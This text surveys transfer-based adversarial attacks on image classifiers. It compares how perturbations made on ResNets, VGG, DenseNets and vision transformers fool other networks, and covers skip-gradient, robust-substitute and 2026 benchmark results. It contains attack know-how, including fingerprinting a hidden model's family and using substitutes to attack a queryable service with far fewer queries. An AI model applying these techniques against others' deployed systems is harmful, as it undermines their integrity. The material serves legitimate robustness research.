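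In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) found that perturbations of a more realistic size transferred strongly between ResNets of different depths. On ImageNet, perturbations of about 16 grey levels made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 on 87% of pictures, and those made on ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-50 on 89%. On CIFAR-10, with about 8 grey levels, almost tripling the depth made no clear difference. Perturbations from a 56-layer ResNet fooled a 164-layer one 87% of the time and a separately trained 56-layer copy 86% of the time.

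Input resolution mattered more in their tests. Perturbations made on a ViT-L/16 with 512-pixel inputs fooled the same architecture with 224-pixel inputs only 43% of the time. Su and colleagues had also noticed that resizing an attacked picture weakens the attack, so they cropped pictures or added a white border instead.

In the 306 pairs Su and colleagues tested, the two VGG networks were the best substitutes for every attack. They suggest that this is because later networks build on VGG's simple convolutional design, but they did not test the idea. Transfer was also asymmetric in some pairs. Perturbations transferred well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but poorly from Inception-v2 to VGG. Both networks take 224-pixel inputs, so cropping and borders can't explain the difference.

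### Can transfer reveal a hidden network's family?

Su and colleagues proposed that an attacker could identify a hidden network's architecture family by submitting adversarial images made using several known architectures and checking which ones fool the hidden network.

The results from Mahmood and colleagues allow a rough test of whether attacks transfer best within an architecture family. They cover vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and BiT (the family of large pre-trained ResNets) on three datasets. For 19 of the 23 victims, the other network whose perturbations fooled the victim most often belonged to the same family.

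All four errors involve BiT networks. Adversarial images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the 50-layer BiT 55% of the time, but those made on a larger BiT fooled it only 28% of the time. In the other three cases, the best substitute was a transformer.

A real attacker would have a harder task, because the test includes only three families, always takes the victim from one of them, and uses only pictures that both networks classified correctly before the attack. A high success rate with a VGG substitute also does not show that the victim is a VGG, because perturbations from VGG networks transfer widely.

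Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, also tested transfer, using a ResNet-50 as the victim. They divided the accuracy lost to transferred perturbations by the accuracy lost to a direct attack. With ten-step PGD at ε = 8 on ImageNet, this ratio was 0.74 when the perturbations came from a newly trained ResNet-50 and at most 0.35 when they came from NASNet, MobileNetV2 or SqueezeNet, so attacks clearly transferred better within the same family. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.72 for MobileNetV2 and 0.66 for the new ResNet-50, but the figures varied enough between runs that this order could be chance.

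Hong and colleagues also attacked a network whose weights they could not see, trained on CIFAR-10 with Google's AutoML service. Substitutes from four families all scored between 0.07 and 0.13 under PGD. The service accepted only whole-number pixel values, and the researchers believe the rounding weakened the attacks. The method can therefore give a useful clue about a hidden network, but it doesn't reliably identify the network's family.

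### Skip connections in the substitute

Wu and colleagues found a way to make ResNets and DenseNets better substitutes. When the gradient passes back through a residual block z + f(z), the block multiplies it by 1 + f′(z). The 1 comes from the skip connection and f′(z) from the layers. Their Skip Gradient Method replaces the factor with

1 + γf′(z)

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the part of the gradient that passes through the layers of three blocks has one-eighth of its usual weight, while the part that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight. The network's predictions don't change.

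They tested PGD with and without this change at ε = 16, using substitutes of different depths and Inception v3 as the victim:

| Substitute | PGD | PGD with the Skip Gradient Method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
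| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

With ordinary PGD, the ResNets' depth made little difference. With the new method, attacks transferred better from deeper substitutes of the same type, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the deeper networks' additional skip connections. The number of skip connections can't be the only cause, and the kind of block must matter too. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have 16 residual blocks, yet their success rates differ by almost 7 points, and ResNet-34 nearly matched ResNet-152, which has 50 blocks.

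The best depth for a substitute also depends on the victim. Shallower substitutes worked better against VGG-19, which is fairly shallow and has no skip connections, while deeper ones tended to work better against Inception v3 and a 154-layer network. Wu and colleagues suspect that similarity between the substitute and the victim explains this, though it could be similarity in design as much as in depth.

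Wang and colleagues combined the method with momentum and retested it on ResNet-50. It raised success on VGG-16 from 58% to 73%, but on a vision transformer only from 15% to 19%.

### Depth and width with shared weights

Two separately trained networks differ in their weights as well as their architecture. Hong and colleagues largely removed the difference in weights by using a "once-for-all" network, from which a developer can cut smaller networks without retraining. The victim was the full network, with four layers per unit, an expansion ratio of 6 and 7×7 kernels. The expansion ratio sets each layer's internal width. The smaller networks served as substitutes. The last two columns give the same ratio of accuracy losses as before, at ε = 8.

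| Layers per unit | Expansion ratio | Kernel size | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

PGD attacks transferred almost perfectly even when the substitute had half the depth, half the internal width and much smaller kernels. A separately trained MobileNetV2 scored only 0.53. Shared weights therefore seem to matter much more than matching depth or width, although MobileNetV2's different design may also have lowered its score.

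The effect of each change is clearer under FGSM. Halving the number of layers lowered the score by 0.06 to 0.11, halving the expansion ratio by 0.11 to 0.15, and shrinking the kernels by 0.13 to 0.15. Depth had the smallest effect in this experiment, but the figures come from a single set of weights, and the sizes of these changes can't be compared on a common scale.

Such a substitute also makes it easier to attack a victim model that the attacker can query. The attack used by Hong and colleagues succeeded on 34% of pictures without a substitute and needed about 2,700 queries on average. When the smaller networks guided its search, it succeeded on 98% to 100% of pictures with 22 to 122 queries.

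### Targeted transfer from a slightly robust substitute

Training can change transfer as much as architecture does. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), used only ResNet-50 substitutes but varied how robust they were. They took publicly released networks, some of them adversarially trained with small ℓ2 budgets, and ran 300-step attacks towards random classes at ε = 16. Success required the victim to predict exactly the chosen class. These are the results for attacks that maximise the target's logit:

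| ℓ2 budget in the substitute's training | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224 picture, changes each value by only 0.07 grey levels. It still nearly doubled the success rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT.

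Springer and colleagues explain the result by the features that networks use. An ordinarily trained network relies partly on fragile patterns that other networks may not share. Making the substitute slightly robust reduces this reliance, so the attack has to change features that more networks use. If the substitute is too robust, it no longer relies on patterns that ordinary victims do use, and transfer to them falls again. Adversarially trained victims don't rely on those patterns either, and success against them kept rising substantially as the substitute became more robust.

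### From convolutional networks to transformers and back

Mahmood and colleagues found that attacks transferred weakly between transformers and convolutional networks. For each pair of networks, they used 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly and reported the best result from FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack. The table gives ImageNet results for perturbations of about 16 grey levels and transformers with 224-pixel inputs.

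| Substitute | ViT-B/16 | BiT, 50 layers | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT, 50 layers | 9.8% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

Attacks transferred better from the transformer to the ResNets than in the other direction. Perturbations from ViT-B fooled the ResNets about 40% to 44% of the time, while perturbations from the ResNets fooled ViT-B about 25% of the time. This fits the finding that perturbations from convolutional networks depend heavily on fine patterns, to which plain transformers are less sensitive.

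A single perturbation can fool both kinds of network even when attacks transfer weakly between them. Mahmood and colleagues built a defence that randomly chose between a ViT and a BiT for each picture. They then attacked it with full access, adding the two networks' gradients and weighting the transformer's by its attention map. The attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet, so at least about 84% of the perturbed pictures must have fooled both networks. Perturbations made on the ViT alone had fooled the BiT only 26% of the time.

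### Does the gap remain in 2026?

A February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows that the gap depends on the attack. They made untargeted perturbations on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16 and tested them on three other convolutional networks and four transformers. The averages below come from their individual results.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | ViT alone |
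|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 7.5% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 90.6% |

MEF searches for perturbations around which the loss stays high, so that small differences between networks matter less. OPS computes gradients on many randomly altered versions of the image. With OPS, the average gap between the two kinds of victim is about 4 points, compared with 27 for the momentum attack.

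Part of that convergence is a ceiling effect, because success rates near 100% hide differences between networks. A gap might reappear at a smaller ε. Many of the stronger attacks also need more computation than the simple ones because they compute several gradients per step.

Attacks built on a transformer seem to transfer to convolutional networks about as well as to other transformers. When Wang and colleagues used a ViT as the substitute, an attack that reduces extreme gradients inside it fooled both the convolutional networks and the other transformers 69% of the time on average. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports that a plain momentum attack on ViT-B fooled six convolutional networks about 51% of the time, while a version that also altered the substitute's attention maps fooled them 84% of the time. According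 to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), transformers are also better substitutes than convolutional networks for attacking MLP-Mixer and the similar ResMLP.

Targeted attacks still often fail to transfer to a plain ViT. The best one in the 2026 benchmark learns how to combine image transformations as it runs. After it ran for 300 steps on ResNet-50, convolutional victims predicted the attacker's chosen class for 79% to 89% of the images, but ViT did so for only 42%. The rates for the other transformers ranged from 75% for PiT, which shrinks its grid of patches in stages, to 94% for Visformer, which combines convolution with self-attention.
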